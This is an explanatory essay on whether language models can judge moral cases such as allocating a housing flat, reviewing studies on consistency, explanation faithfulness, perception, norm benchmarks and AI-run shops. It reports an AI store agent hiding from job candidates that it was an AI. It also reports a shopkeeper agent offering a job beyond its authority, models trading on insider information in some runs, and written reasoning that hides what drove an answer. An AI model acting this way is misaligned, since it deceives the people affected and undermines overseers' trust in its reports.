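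Libert and colleagues consider two explanations for these results. A model may have a stable way of judging, which the wording disrupts, in which case training could reduce the errors. Or it may have no stable way of judging and only respond to the wording, in which case developers and offices would have to control the situations in which they use the model.

Both explanations fit these data, but an earlier experiment in the same paper shows that some models are very steady when one option is clearly wrong. Seven models were invited to trade illegally on inside information, with varying amounts of randomness in how they chose each word. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B almost never did so at any randomness setting. DeepSeek V3.1 did so in 5% of runs at the lowest setting and 53% at a middle one. The three newer jobs, by contrast, were designed to have two defensible options.

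That makes the instability less alarming for the flat than it first appears, since either household may be a defensible choice. But it's still unfair to the applicants. If the man loses because a clerk typed "currently residing in" instead of "living in", nobody could defend that reason to him. No people did the three jobs, so we don't know how much the same rewording would have swayed a caseworker.

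### Whether a model's choices fit one ranking

If illness matters more than children's schooling, and schooling matters more than time spent in shelters, then illness should matter more than time in shelters. Logicians call this transitivity. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do large language models rank moral values?* that a system can't be weighing values against each other if its choices are circular.

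They tested five models on pairs of one-sentence wrongs, such as an act that physically hurts someone and an act of disloyalty, and had the model say which was worse. The wrongs violated seven different values, which makes 21 pairs. The researchers used six sets of examples, from severe to mild, and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 60 complete sets of choices across the five models. They then applied three standards:

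- Some ranking of the seven values agrees with the model's more probable choice in every pair. This held in 36 of the 60 sets.
- Some ranking agrees with every choice, and the model gives each of those choices a probability of at least 0.9. This held in 8 sets.
- The model behaves as if it held several complete rankings and drew one at random each time. This held in 13 sets.

GPT-5.2 did best, meeting the first standard in 10 of its 12 sets and the second in six. Even 36 out of 60 is far better than chance. A model that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a ranking in about one set in 416, because only 5,040 of the 2²¹ ways to choose the winners of 21 pairs form a ranking.

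However, swapping the order within each pair gave a different ranking or a different set of contradictions in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst wrong to the second least serious. A ranking is weak evidence of how a model judges these wrongs unless it stays the same after the swap. If the values always appear in a fixed order, a model that prefers whichever option comes first will also produce a perfect ranking, and reversing the order will reverse that ranking.

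Wasson and colleagues also show that averaging can hide the problem. When they combined each model's answers across all its sets, four of the five models appeared to share a sensible ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For three of these models, that ranking didn't match any single set of the model's choices.

For example, suppose that in one set of housing cases a model ranks illness above schooling with probability 0.9, schooling above time in shelters with probability 0.9, and illness above time in shelters with probability 0.4. Its choices go in a circle, because it usually ranks time in shelters above illness. In a second set, the same three probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, so the circle runs in the other direction. Averaged across the two sets, each probability is 0.65. This looks like a clear ranking of illness first, schooling second and time in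 shelters third, but the model followed it in neither set.

There are good replies to this study too. The researchers took each choice from the first token of the answer, with reasoning switched off, and models often reach different conclusions when they can reason first. The researchers also couldn't test Claude, because its developer doesn't release the probabilities the method needs. A value's rank could also reasonably change between sets of examples, since a severe betrayal may be worse than a mild injury.

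The demand for a single ranking is also disputable. If Chang is right that some options are on a par, a person may have to choose between two of them without thinking either is worse. Someone who compares three such options in pairs, and must answer each time with only a number, could choose A over B, B over C and C over A without being irrational. Parity wouldn't excuse the order effects, though. People show order effects too, but Wasson and colleagues cite earlier research in which human moral judgements were transitive.

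### Fine words and actual choices

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined the explanations that 13 models gave for their answers to six classic dilemmas, such as whether to steal a drug to save a dying wife. They sorted the explanations by psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. Stages 1 and 2 are about punishment and self-interest, stages 3 and 4 about social expectations and rules, and stages 5 and 6 about abstract principles. About half of human answers are at stage 4 and about a fifth are at stages 5 and 6, while 86% of the models' answers were at stages 5 and 6.

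The models used this elevated style across the dilemmas, with average stages ranging only from 5.28 for one about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Telling them to reason step by step made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this *moral ventriloquism*, meaning that post-training has taught models to use the language of mature moral reasoning but not to reason that way.

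The evidence for this is weaker than the name suggests. A moral philosopher would also appeal to principles in all six dilemmas, and that wouldn't mean she wasn't thinking about them. Two explanations can both be at stage 5 of Kohlberg's scheme and have nothing else in common. The researchers admit that the result may be partly circular, since developers reward answers about rights and dignity, and the scheme gives such answers its highest scores. Language models also did the scoring.

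The researchers also found that some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave lofty reasons for choices that the researchers assigned to lower stages. This would matter more than their other finding if it held up, but Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people can defend either choice in most of his dilemmas at any stage. A better test would have a model state a principle and then decide a case in which that principle clearly favours one side. If the housing model writes that the sickest applicant must come first and then picks the healthier one without explaining why, its choice conflicts with its reasons.

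A model's written reasons may not have produced its choice, even when the two agree. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* cites experiments in which researchers planted a bias in the prompt and models wrote plausible justifications for the biased answer without mentioning it. Another study it cites found that as models became more capable, their written reasoning became a less faithful guide to how they reached their answers. Cox similarly argued that judges' published reasons often differ from the ones that moved them. An office that questions a model's explanation can't be sure of learning why the model chose the man, and the same is sometimes true when it questions the official who signed the letter.

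### What lies inside the model

Researchers can also bypass the explanations and study the model's internal states. One common method is to train a small program, called a probe, to predict some fact from the numbers inside the model as it processes a file. If the probe can predict whether the applicant is ill, the model's states contain that information, but the model doesn't necessarily use it. A probe might also detect whether the file uses British or American spelling, which should not affect who gets the flat.

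To find out whether the model uses a state, researchers have to change that state and see what happens. They used this method to show that Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board affected its predictions. In the housing model, they could leave the text of the man's file unchanged but alter the state that seems to represent his illness, so that the model continued as if he were well. If the model's preference for him then weakened, the state would have contributed to the recommendation.

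That still wouldn't prove that the state represents illness, because it might represent only the phrase "heart condition". The researchers would have to check that it also became active for "sees a cardiologist every month" and stayed inactive for "a heart-warming letter of support". They would also have to check that the change hadn't simply damaged the model, for instance by testing whether it could still answer other questions about the file.

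Some work of this kind has examined morality. Kasat and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Schacht and Lanquillon disabled parts of models and identified clusters of neurons specialised for different moral values. Shaw and colleagues describe a 2026 Anthropic study of how a language model represents emotions. It found internal states that tend to become active in situations people associate with a particular emotion, and evidence that states related to desperation may drive a model to act unethically.

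Such states could help explain why an unpleasant story changes a verdict, although nobody has shown that they caused the shifts in Shaw's experiments. They might also direct a model's attention in the way Véliz and Shoemaker thought only feelings could. None of this shows that the model feels anything.

Good answers can also come from a badly flawed internal picture. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained neural networks of the kind used in language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks gave valid directions almost every time. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the directions implied, it contained streets that couldn't exist. Closing just 1% of the streets cut one network's accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%, because it couldn't handle the detours.

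In 2025, members of the same group trained a network on the orbits of planets. It predicted the orbits well, but when they trained it further to predict the forces, it didn't arrive at Newton's law of gravity. The networks in both experiments had each learned from one narrow kind of data, so current language models, which learn from far more, don't necessarily have the same fault. The experiments are still a reason to test a housing model with the equivalent of a closed street. An office could tell it that the hostels have shut or that the lift is broken, and see whether the rest of its advice changes accordingly.

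No study has yet traced a moral verdict from the relevant facts to the answer. According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, researchers can find causal links between internal states in smaller models, but not well enough to confirm that a verdict rests on morally relevant considerations. A housing office usually couldn't try this, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't let customers inspect or alter the insides of their leading models. The office can still change the files before any real household depends on the result.

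## How models decide when nobody has picked out what matters

When an office edits the man's file to test its model, someone has already decided that his heart condition matters and his surname doesn't. Anyone who writes a vignette makes the same kind of decision, and Lazar considers that decision most of what it takes to notice what matters in a case. So good results on vignettes don't show what a model will do when the important fact is one answer among fifty on a form, is visible only through an open door, or hasn't come up yet.

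A model also has more ways to go wrong in such cases. Suppose it recommends the man, and the mother and her children spend the weekend in a car. Any of four faults could explain this:

- Perception: the model had a photo of the sister's flat and took a cupboard door for the door of a second bedroom.
- Missing information: nobody told it about the Friday deadline, and it didn't ask.
- Consistency: it picked the man this time but would have picked the mother if the office had run the files again.
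- Judgement: it had all the facts and gave some of them the wrong weight.

A better camera won't fix a model's failure to account for a deadline, and giving it more facts won't stop its answer from changing between runs. Studies often report a single score that reflects all of these faults, so a low score alone doesn't show which ones caused it.

### Fifty answers and no hint

Pokharel and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the office's situation, using real intake forms from St. Louis. Between 2021 and 2024, 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people answered questionnaires of roughly 35 to 54 questions. The forms didn't show which answers mattered most. The questions asked where the person usually slept, whether they had gone to hospital by ambulance, whether anyone thought they owed money, and whether they avoided seeking help when they were ill.

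The records were confidential, so the researchers used only models they could run on their own computers. They chose Llama 3 8B and a DeepSeek chat model with seven billion parameters, both small models from 2024. For about 40% of all possible pairs of households, they gave each model both households' answers and asked which household should get transitional housing. They then combined the choices into one list, ranking households by how much time a walker would spend at each while moving from household to household, more often towards those the model preferred. They ran the whole procedure twice for each model.

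The table shows how closely the lists agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. The official score is the VI-SPDAT, a points system that more than a thousand North American communities have used. The columns for the official score give one figure for each run.

| Group | Llama's two runs | DeepSeek's two runs | Llama and the official score | DeepSeek and the official score |
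|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18, −0.19 | 0.12, 0.07 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07, −0.20 | 0.22, 0.17 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15, −0.16 | 0.06, 0.04 |

The worst of these results is the disagreement between two runs of the same model. The procedure compared each household with well over a hundred others on average, so a model with even a weak but consistent preference about who should come first would have produced similar lists both times. Something other than the households' circumstances probably drove many of the choices, possibly the order of the two files, which has affected models' choices in other experiments.

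The researchers also looked for the answers that best predicted a household's place on the list. In Llama's first ranking of families, the strongest predictor was "couch-hopping", with a weight of 0.57. Its synonym "couch-surfing" had a weight of −0.02. The mother could have used either word for her nights at her sister's. Perhaps only a few families gave some of these answers, which would make the weights unreliable, but the most influential answers also changed almost completely between runs, and they often included questions that people had left blank.

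The disagreement with the official score is harder to interpret. Critics have found the VI-SPDAT biased against some groups and too simple for complex needs, so a good judge might depart from it. The models were also asked which household to prioritise for transitional housing, without being told that the most vulnerable should come first. A model could read every form correctly and still disagree with a vulnerability score because it favoured households likely to keep a home. This could explain some of Llama's negative figures, though not why its two lists differ so much.

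Pokharel and colleagues also checked which rankings predicted who had received intensive help. They measured the chance that a ranking put a household that received help above one that didn't, so a coin toss would score 0.5. For single adults, the official score reached about 0.69, Llama about 0.62 and DeepSeek about 0.52. For families and young people, no ranking, including the official ones, scored above 0.57. Who got help also depended on whether a suitable home was free, which no questionnaire records.

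### When lay people and models agree

The same researchers found steadier behaviour with the ten pairs of short household profiles. Because these profiles were already public, the researchers could test larger models, including GPT-4, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They gave each model each pair ten times. A model usually gave the same answer each time, but it might favour the needier household in one pair and the household with better prospects in the next, so it followed no clear policy overall.

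In an earlier experiment, 458 non-experts had behaved in much the same way. When the researchers removed the profiles and gave only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, both people and models settled on a policy. GPT-3.5 nearly always chose the household at higher risk, while the other seven models leaned towards the one at lower risk. Switching to another supplier's model could therefore change which households an office favours.

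Pokharel and colleagues conclude that models resemble lay people in these comparisons, but the resemblance is in the overall pattern and isn't complete. Asking people to predict the outcomes first moved about a third of them from favouring need to favouring good prospects, while the same step barely affected the models. Lay people are also a low standard, because an office employs caseworkers for knowledge the public lacks.

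GPT-4 at first refused to choose, saying it wasn't qualified, so the researchers repeated the question until it picked a household. The experiment required a choice, but office staff might have welcomed the refusal, which was a form of deferral.

The study doesn't show whether the long forms or the small models caused the inconsistency between runs, because no large model ranked the real records. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the study with a model from late 2026. An office could run its own test by giving a current model the same hundred files twice, in a different order each time.

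### Reading a room

Some of what a caseworker learns never gets onto a form. If she visits the sister's flat, she may see the brother-in-law in the kitchen doorway with his arms folded while everyone else keeps their voices down. A model with a video of the visit would have to recognise the tension before it could consider it in a decision.

In *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (2025), Garcia, McMahon and colleagues tested more than 350 models on 250 three-second clips of people doing things. At least ten people had rated each clip on features such as how close together the people in it were, whether they were communicating, and how pleasant the scene was. For each model, the researchers used 200 of the clips to fit a formula that predicted these ratings from the model's internal numbers, then tested the formula on the other 50.

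Image and video models did well at predicting physical ratings, such as the size of the space, but worse at predicting social ones. For every social rating, the best predictor was a language model, although the language models received no videos, just one-sentence captions that people had written after watching them. The social ratings were therefore predicted best when a person had already put the scene into words, as the writer of a vignette does.

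The finding covers older kinds of systems. The researchers tested 348 image models, eight video models and about two dozen language models, including GPT-2, but no chatbots that answer questions about videos. A later study of the same clips, *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025), found that part of what vision models lacked was explicit information about how people's bodies were positioned in three dimensions. Most of the models predicted the ratings better when given this information. This looks like a fault of perception, and engineers can work on it without deciding any moral question.

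### Choosing what to do next

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu et al., 2025) tests whether models can interpret a scene and choose an action. It has 1,853 multiple-choice questions about videos that people filmed with wearable cameras. The model has to pick the best action and the best reason for it. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and the person wearing the camera could step in to help, keep away for safety, or get to dry ground first. The test counts the last option as correct.

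Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, getting both right on 54% of the questions. GPT-4.1 scored 50%, GPT-4o 40% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 36%, while people averaged 92%. The researchers used a question only after two people had checked its answer, and they settled any disagreements themselves, which partly explains the high human scores. The models also received no sound and only one still image per second.

Rezaei and colleagues then read the models' written reasoning on 100 questions to see where it went wrong. They attributed more than 70% of the errors to the models' grasp of social norms and less than a quarter to perception. In the stronger models, a larger share of the remaining errors were about which of two conflicting norms should come first.

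That division is less clear than it sounds. In one of the paper's examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro mistakes a scene for a leg-press exercise and decides to support the lift. The error began with misreading the scene, though someone who read only the conclusion might blame the model's grasp of gym etiquette. A model's written reasoning may also not be what produced its answer.

*EgoGapBench* (2026) suggests that some models confuse what is happening in a scene with what they should do about it. In a pilot study with 543 of its questions, researchers added an option describing an action visible in the clip. In the worse of two comparisons, models chose this option 52% of the time and accuracy fell to 32%. When the extra option came from an unrelated video, models chose it about 10% of the time and accuracy was 63%. A housing model with the same fault might notice that the office has always closed files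 after 14 days and conclude that it should close this one.

### Without a list of options

In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) object to the multiple-choice format because an agent in real life has to think of possible actions without being given a list. They also dispute some of *EgoNormia*'s answers. In a clip of someone mowing a lawn, the expected answer is to rake up the cuttings next, although the person is halfway along a strip and has good reason to keep mowing.

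Their own test asks models to propose actions and support them. For 190 clips, people wrote down the visible facts, the reasons those facts give, and the actions those reasons support, with about three reasonable actions per clip. A program gives each model three scores between 0 and 1. *A* measures how well its proposed actions match the list, *F* does the same for facts, and *S* measures whether it attached the right facts and reasons to each action. The combined score for a clip is

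R = (A × F × S)^(1/3)

so a model can't make up for a zero on one part by doing well on the others. GPT-5.2 did best of the 12 models, with an average of 0.385. It scored 0.42 for facts, 0.38 for support and 0.37 for actions. Most of the others, including Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4, had the same weakness: they recovered facts better than they recovered the range of reasonable actions.

Many sensible actions seem to be missing from the list, so these scores don't mean that models behave unreasonably 60% of the time. Three people each proposed one action for 30 of the clips, and their actions scored 0.26 on average for matching the list. Models that had to propose a single action scored between 0.28 and 0.39 on the full set, though the two groups didn't do the same task under the same conditions. The score also depends fairly little on the reasons given. When the researchers submitted the right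 facts and actions with the wrong reasons, the result was still 0.83.

The weakness in proposing actions may be the most useful finding for the housing office, because its question, "Who should get the flat?", is also a kind of multiple choice, with two answers. An experienced official might think of a third, such as giving the man the flat and paying part of the sister's bills so that the family can stay until the next vacancy. A model could recall every fact in both files and still not suggest this.

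### The clean mug

Sometimes a model has all the facts and still doesn't apply a rule that people take for granted. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues tested this in *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026), using written scenes about household tasks a robot might do. For example, someone asks for "the mug" when there is one clean mug and two with old coffee in them. They mean the clean one if they want a drink, but probably a dirty one if they are washing up.

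The researchers generated 9,000 such scenes from 51 they had tested on people. GPT-4.1 picked the expected object in about 60% of them, and in 99.6% when the researchers added a list of the norms to follow, such as serving with clean items and dealing with broken glass first. GPT-4o mini rose from 51% to 94%. Most of the other models, all small ones from 2024 or 2025, improved less.

GPT-4.1 had presumably processed plenty of text about not drinking from other people's dirty mugs. So the scene contained the facts and the model could apply the norm, but it often failed to connect the two without a reminder. Abrams and colleagues instead interpret the results as evidence that models don't know these norms well.

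The reminder was generous, though, because the researchers had built the correct answers from the same nine norms and conflicts they put on the list. People weren't unanimous either. Depending on the norm, 31% to 65% of their responses named only the expected object, so GPT-4.1's 60% may not be far below what a person would score.

The mother's file could cause the same kind of mistake. A model that reads "staying with family" may treat her as housed, even though it could explain, if asked, that someone who has to leave on Friday is about to be homeless. One line of guidance might correct this, but its writer would have to foresee the problem.

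### A shopkeeper that anyone can talk to

All of these tests end when the model answers. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, and the shop lost money. It consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, through a chat service. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the fridge.

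Anthropic's second report on *Project Vend* (2025) covers the newer Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5, which had better tools and stricter instructions. Weeks with a loss became rare. The table sorts some mistakes from both phases by their main fault.

| What the shopkeeper did | Main fault | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Sold metal cubes for less than they cost, having quoted prices without any research | Missing information | The new system always showed what each item had cost, and instructions made the model check prices before quoting |
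| Agreed that a staff discount was pointless when 99% of customers were staff, announced its end, and brought discounts back within days | Consistency | Discounts fell by about 80% after Anthropic added a second agent as manager |
| Ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells for $15 | Judgement | Prices and sales improved in general |
| Nearly agreed to a contract fixing the price of onions for January, which a US law of 1958 forbids | Missing information, or failure to recall it | An employee mentioned the law and the manager agent cancelled the plan |
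| Accepted an employee's claim, with no evidence, that a whole department had voted for the name a colleague had suggested for the manager | Judgement | Anthropic's staff had to step in |

Anthropic found that making the model follow procedures was one of the most effective changes. It also changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period, so we can't tell from the sales figures how much each change helped.

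The second agent helped less than the fall in discounts suggests. It was the same underlying model as the shopkeeper, in the role of chief executive, and it approved the shopkeeper's requests for leniency toward customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop the full price. A housing office that used a second copy of its model to check the first might get a similar result.

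The onion contract resembles the case of the mug. The ban on trading in onions is a well-known curiosity, and the model could probably have described it if asked about it. But the employee's message was about a purchase, and nothing in it pointed to a legal problem. The model made more basic mistakes when an employee reported shoplifting. It offered the employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's legal minimum.

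In the first phase, the model also invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and the next day it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. This episode doesn't fit neatly under any of the four faults, and Anthropic doesn't know what caused it.

Newer models and added procedures did little to stop people from talking the shopkeeper into things. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them run a business like a friend who wants to be nice. Many of the customers were trying to trick it for fun, which ordinary shoppers rarely do. But housing applicants have far stronger reasons to press their case than someone who wants a cheap metal cube. If a housing agent gives way to whoever writes most often, it will favour families with persistent advocates over the man who plays down his illness.

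### A shop with employees

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and put Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, in charge of it. The company gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the task of making a profit. Luna chose the products, set the prices and hired the staff. Its early mistakes were mostly about stock, such as ordering too many candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes a café that the company runs the same way, where the agent ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove. When the staff pointed this out, the agent suggested using a high-speed oven, which would probably have made the eggs explode.

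Luna also made decisions that raised moral questions nobody had pointed out to it. A summary of Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* reports that Luna chose not to tell some job candidates that it was an AI, because it judged that knowing this would make them less likely to take the job. The issue of honesty would be obvious in a vignette about an employer who hides this, but Luna met it as one detail in hiring staff for a shop that was meant to make a profit.

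In August, Luna, an AI store manager, recommended dismissing an employee. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no further action. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. People at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

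A co-founder of Andon Labs said that a human manager would probably have acted much sooner. Patience with a struggling employee can be a good decision, but Luna was patient at least partly because a document had been lost. The eventual recommendation isn't strong evidence of good judgement either, because the company nearly suggested the answer in its question. Andon Labs formally employs all the staff and guarantees their pay, so the employee had protection that many people affected by an AI decision would lack.

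The shop hadn't made a profit by August. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a September SFGate report that the original $100,000 was down to $60,000. It also quotes an IEEE Spectrum article in which a clerk describes working for Luna. In photos of the shop floor, Luna keeps mistaking a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asking him to remove it. He sometimes ignores its requests to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the shop unattended. He still calls Luna a "decent manager" and says it is flexible when people need time off.

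The clerk can overrule Luna because he is standing in the shop and can see that the coaster is an electrical cover. A caseworker who had only the model's summary of the mother's file couldn't check the model this way, because she couldn't see what the summary had left out.

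## What knowledge and judgement would have to be added

The caseworker could read the mother's original form instead of the model's summary, but the form has no box for the brother-in-law either, so somebody would have to ring the sister. The office would still have to say which of the old decisions in its archive it regrets, and the call wouldn't show whether past flats went to the people they helped most. Each of these gaps needs a different addition, and an office that pays for the wrong one will see little improvement.

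### Saying which past choices were mistakes

Since records of choices are compatible with any set of values, the office has to supply some assumptions before a model can learn priorities from its archive. It might write down these:

- In the winter of 2021, staff shortages left many single adults' forms unread, so decisions from those months are not evidence of what the office values.
- A decision that a tribunal reversed was a mistake.
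- Children count in a household's favour, but the parents' marital status never counts.

With these, the model can learn things nobody wrote down, such as how much overcrowding the staff have treated as equal to a serious illness.

The assumptions can be wrong, and the office can't use the archive to correct them. A retired official might insist that the office deliberately passed over single adults that winter. An old memo could confirm this, but it couldn't show that the policy was fair. The office can at least measure how much the dispute matters by having the model decide 100 old pairs of files under each assumption. If 92 come out the same way, people need to argue about only the other eight. Writing the assumptions down also lets applicants object to them, which they can't do when a programmer quietly cleans the data.

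### Facts the file leaves out

The system can easily get some of the missing facts by asking the sister how long the family can stay and the man whether he can manage four flights of stairs. Other questions are harder on the applicant. The mother may fear that an honest answer will lead to a visit from child protection, and a demand for full medical records may put off a man who already plays down his illness. So the office has to decide what it is entitled to ask as well as what would be useful to know.

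Models are fairly good at identifying missing information when told to. In the first experiment by Kilov and colleagues, the instructions asked every model what else it would want to know, and raters preferred the answers of four of the six models to people's answers. But an agent working through 400 files has to notice by itself that it should stop. A compulsory step may be more dependable, as it was for Anthropic's shopkeeper. Here, the agent would have to confirm where each household will sleep next week before recommending anyone.

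Once the office knows about Friday, it still has to compare a family's nights in a car with a sick man's winter in shelters.

### Choosing which question to ask

Nobody can ask about everything, and some questions waste the other person's time. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies this problem with robot arms.

Suppose a person shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee. She always keeps the mug away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it passes to people. The robot's program has a list of features, such as the mug's distance from the laptop, from a person, and from an apple on the table, and has to learn how much weight she gives each one. It first sorts them into features she demonstrated well, features she demonstrated badly, and features that don't matter. It keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it learned about people, and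 gives the distance from the apple a weight close to zero.

Then it shows her two possible movements and asks which she prefers. Out of all the pairs it could show, it picks the one whose answer should remove the most uncertainty about the weights, *w*:

I(w; q) = H(w) − E[H(w | q)]

Here H measures uncertainty, so the formula is the uncertainty before her answer, *q*, minus the average uncertainty after it. The program's uncertainty about the laptop and the apple is already low, so it compares movements that differ in their distance from people. It can also prompt her to concentrate on that distance.

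A housing office could use the same method with invented households. Suppose its past decisions show clearly that illness matters but leave a 50% chance that overcrowding does too. The model shows a senior caseworker two equally ill households, one of which lives in a single room. If the office cares about overcrowding, she would pick the crowded household 90% of the time, and if it doesn't, 50%. Picking the crowded household therefore raises the probability that the office cares about overcrowding from 50% to 64%, while picking the other lowers it to 17%. If the households had differed only in illness, her answer would have left the probability at 50%.

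In simulations, Merker and colleagues found that their choice of questions beat the standard method by an average of 13% after five questions across 20 set-ups, and by 30.8% in the most favourable one. They also tested it on 12 people. Better questions helped the program recover the right weights, as did advice on what to look at, and the two together helped more than the sum of their separate effects.

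That study gave the program two advantages that an office wouldn't have. The researchers told it which features the teaching had neglected, and they told the participants what the robot was supposed to value. When a program has to sort the features itself and gets one wrong, it throws away something it had learned correctly.

In simulations with only one neglected feature, the advice about what to look at helped at first but then made the results worse, because answers about a single feature don't show how to balance it against the others. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the feature she had been told to watch. A caseworker who answered only questions about overcrowding would teach the model that overcrowding matters, but not whether it matters more than a heart condition.

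### What happened to the people turned down

If the man loses the flat within a year, the office will hear about it. It probably won't hear what became of the mother. A model that learns from the office's results therefore learns mostly from the people it housed, which can point it in the wrong direction. Suppose the office traced everyone a year later and found this:

| Group | Housed, and had a home a year later | Turned down, and had a home a year later | Difference |
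|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Single adults | 60% | 20% | 40 points |

Judging by the last column, a flat seems to make four times as much difference to a single adult as to a family, since most of the families found somewhere else to live. Families look like the better choice only if the first column is read alone.

Even these figures could mislead, because the office may have turned down the families who had relatives to fall back on. Random selection can remove this problem. In 2008, Oregon had more applicants for a public health insurance programme than places, so the state drew names at random, which let researchers compare people who were otherwise alike. In *The Oregon Experiment* (2013), Baicker and colleagues reported that after about two years the insurance had reduced depression and financial strain but had not clearly improved blood pressure or cholesterol.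 An office would learn what its flats achieve in the same way if it drew lots between households with equally strong claims and followed up both those it housed and those it did not.

The AI system would not learn which results to aim for. A 40-point difference in how many people keep a home doesn't settle whether a single adult should come before a child who would otherwise change schools twice in a year. Some harms also take far longer than a year to show up.

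### Wisdom as managing one's own reasoning

Someone still has to judge which considerations should decide a particular case, and that takes practical wisdom. Groff and Symons thought no trained system could have it. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, treat it as something engineers could try to build.

"Imagining and Building Wise Machines" defines wisdom as the ability to deal with problems that calculation can't solve. In these problems, the values at stake may have no common measure, the situation may be new, nobody may be able to list the possible outcomes, or the decision may change what the person wants. The paper gives the example of Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows the patient's history better.

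Daphne uses strategies at two levels. The lower level consists of rules of thumb, such as "trust your judgement" and "trust people who know more". These conflict, so she also needs higher-level strategies for managing her own thinking, which psychologists call *metacognition*. They help her get the facts a rule requires, choose between conflicting rules, and reject a result that makes no sense. Johnson and colleagues list six of these strategies, and the table shows how each applies to the flat.

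| Strategy | What it involves | At the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | Knowing what one doesn't know, and that one may be wrong | Noticing that the file gives no end date for the stay at the sister's |
| Epistemic deference | Giving way to someone with more expertise | Accepting the cardiologist's opinion about the stairs |
| Scenario flexibility | Considering different ways things could turn out | Asking what happens if the sister's landlord objects |
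| Context adaptability | Seeing how a case resembles others and how it differs | Realising that a motel is not a hostel, though the form calls both "temporary accommodation" |
| Perspective seeking | Drawing on other people's points of view | Asking each household what it would lose |
| Viewpoint balancing | Recognising conflicting interests and reconciling them | Housing the man and helping with the sister's bills until the next vacancy |

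The first five would improve almost any decision about the flat. The sixth is the most directly relevant to the decision, but also the vaguest. If no arrangement suits both households, recognising that their interests conflict doesn't determine whose should take priority.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that developers should aim for the right strategies instead of the right values, because people disagree about values, cultures differ, and today's norms may turn out to be bad. One example is a bias towards inaction, where the system avoids any action that might be harmful according to any of several conflicting norms. That is sensible for an agent about to delete a file, but at the housing office it would leave the flat empty. Cheung and colleagues also found that models already favoured inaction more than people did. Johnson and colleagues add that a wise system would have to supervise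 this rule and avoid overconfidence. But deciding when to overrule it requires a view about which harms are worse, so the strategy still depends on values.

They suggest two changes to training. Developers usually reward a model's answer and not how it chose to approach the problem, so the model can please a judge for the wrong reasons. The first suggestion is to train the model to recognise when a case calls for humility, for example, and then train it to act humbly. The second is to train both skills at once, by having the model explain its choice of strategy and defend it when wise people cross-examine it. Somebody would have to choose those people, and an office that chose only its longest-serving officials might get a model with their blind spots.

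To test a model, Johnson and colleagues would begin with the method psychologists use on people. Participants read about a social conflict and say how it might develop or how they would resolve it, and raters score the reasoning. For a model, the conflicts would have to be new, so that it couldn't repeat published answers, and detailed enough to resemble real situations. Some should be problems an AI agent might face itself.

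Raters could still give high marks to a model that has only learned to sound humble. A more informative test would measure whether the humility affects what the model does. The model should ask about the sister's deadline if the office removes it from the file, but stop asking and decide if the deadline is there.

All of this is a plan, and the paper reports no system trained this way. Many of the faults it lists come from 2024 models, although the journal version came out in 2026. Warwick Business School's *Coding wisdom* reports that the researchers next want to work with companies on computational models of human wisdom. Skill at hard problems doesn't seem to bring wisdom automatically. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out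 what the user wanted. That is one writer's impression, though he says most feedback on the model has been negative.

### When to decide and when to ask

Humility is easiest to put into practice as a number. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the office and a wrong one costs 4. The model can pass a case to a caseworker, who is right 95% of the time, but her time costs 0.25. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the average value of letting it decide alone is

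p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4 = 5p − 4

The average value of asking the caseworker is

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 4 − 0.25 = 0.50

The first is larger only if *p* is above 0.90, so the model should decide alone above that level and ask below it.

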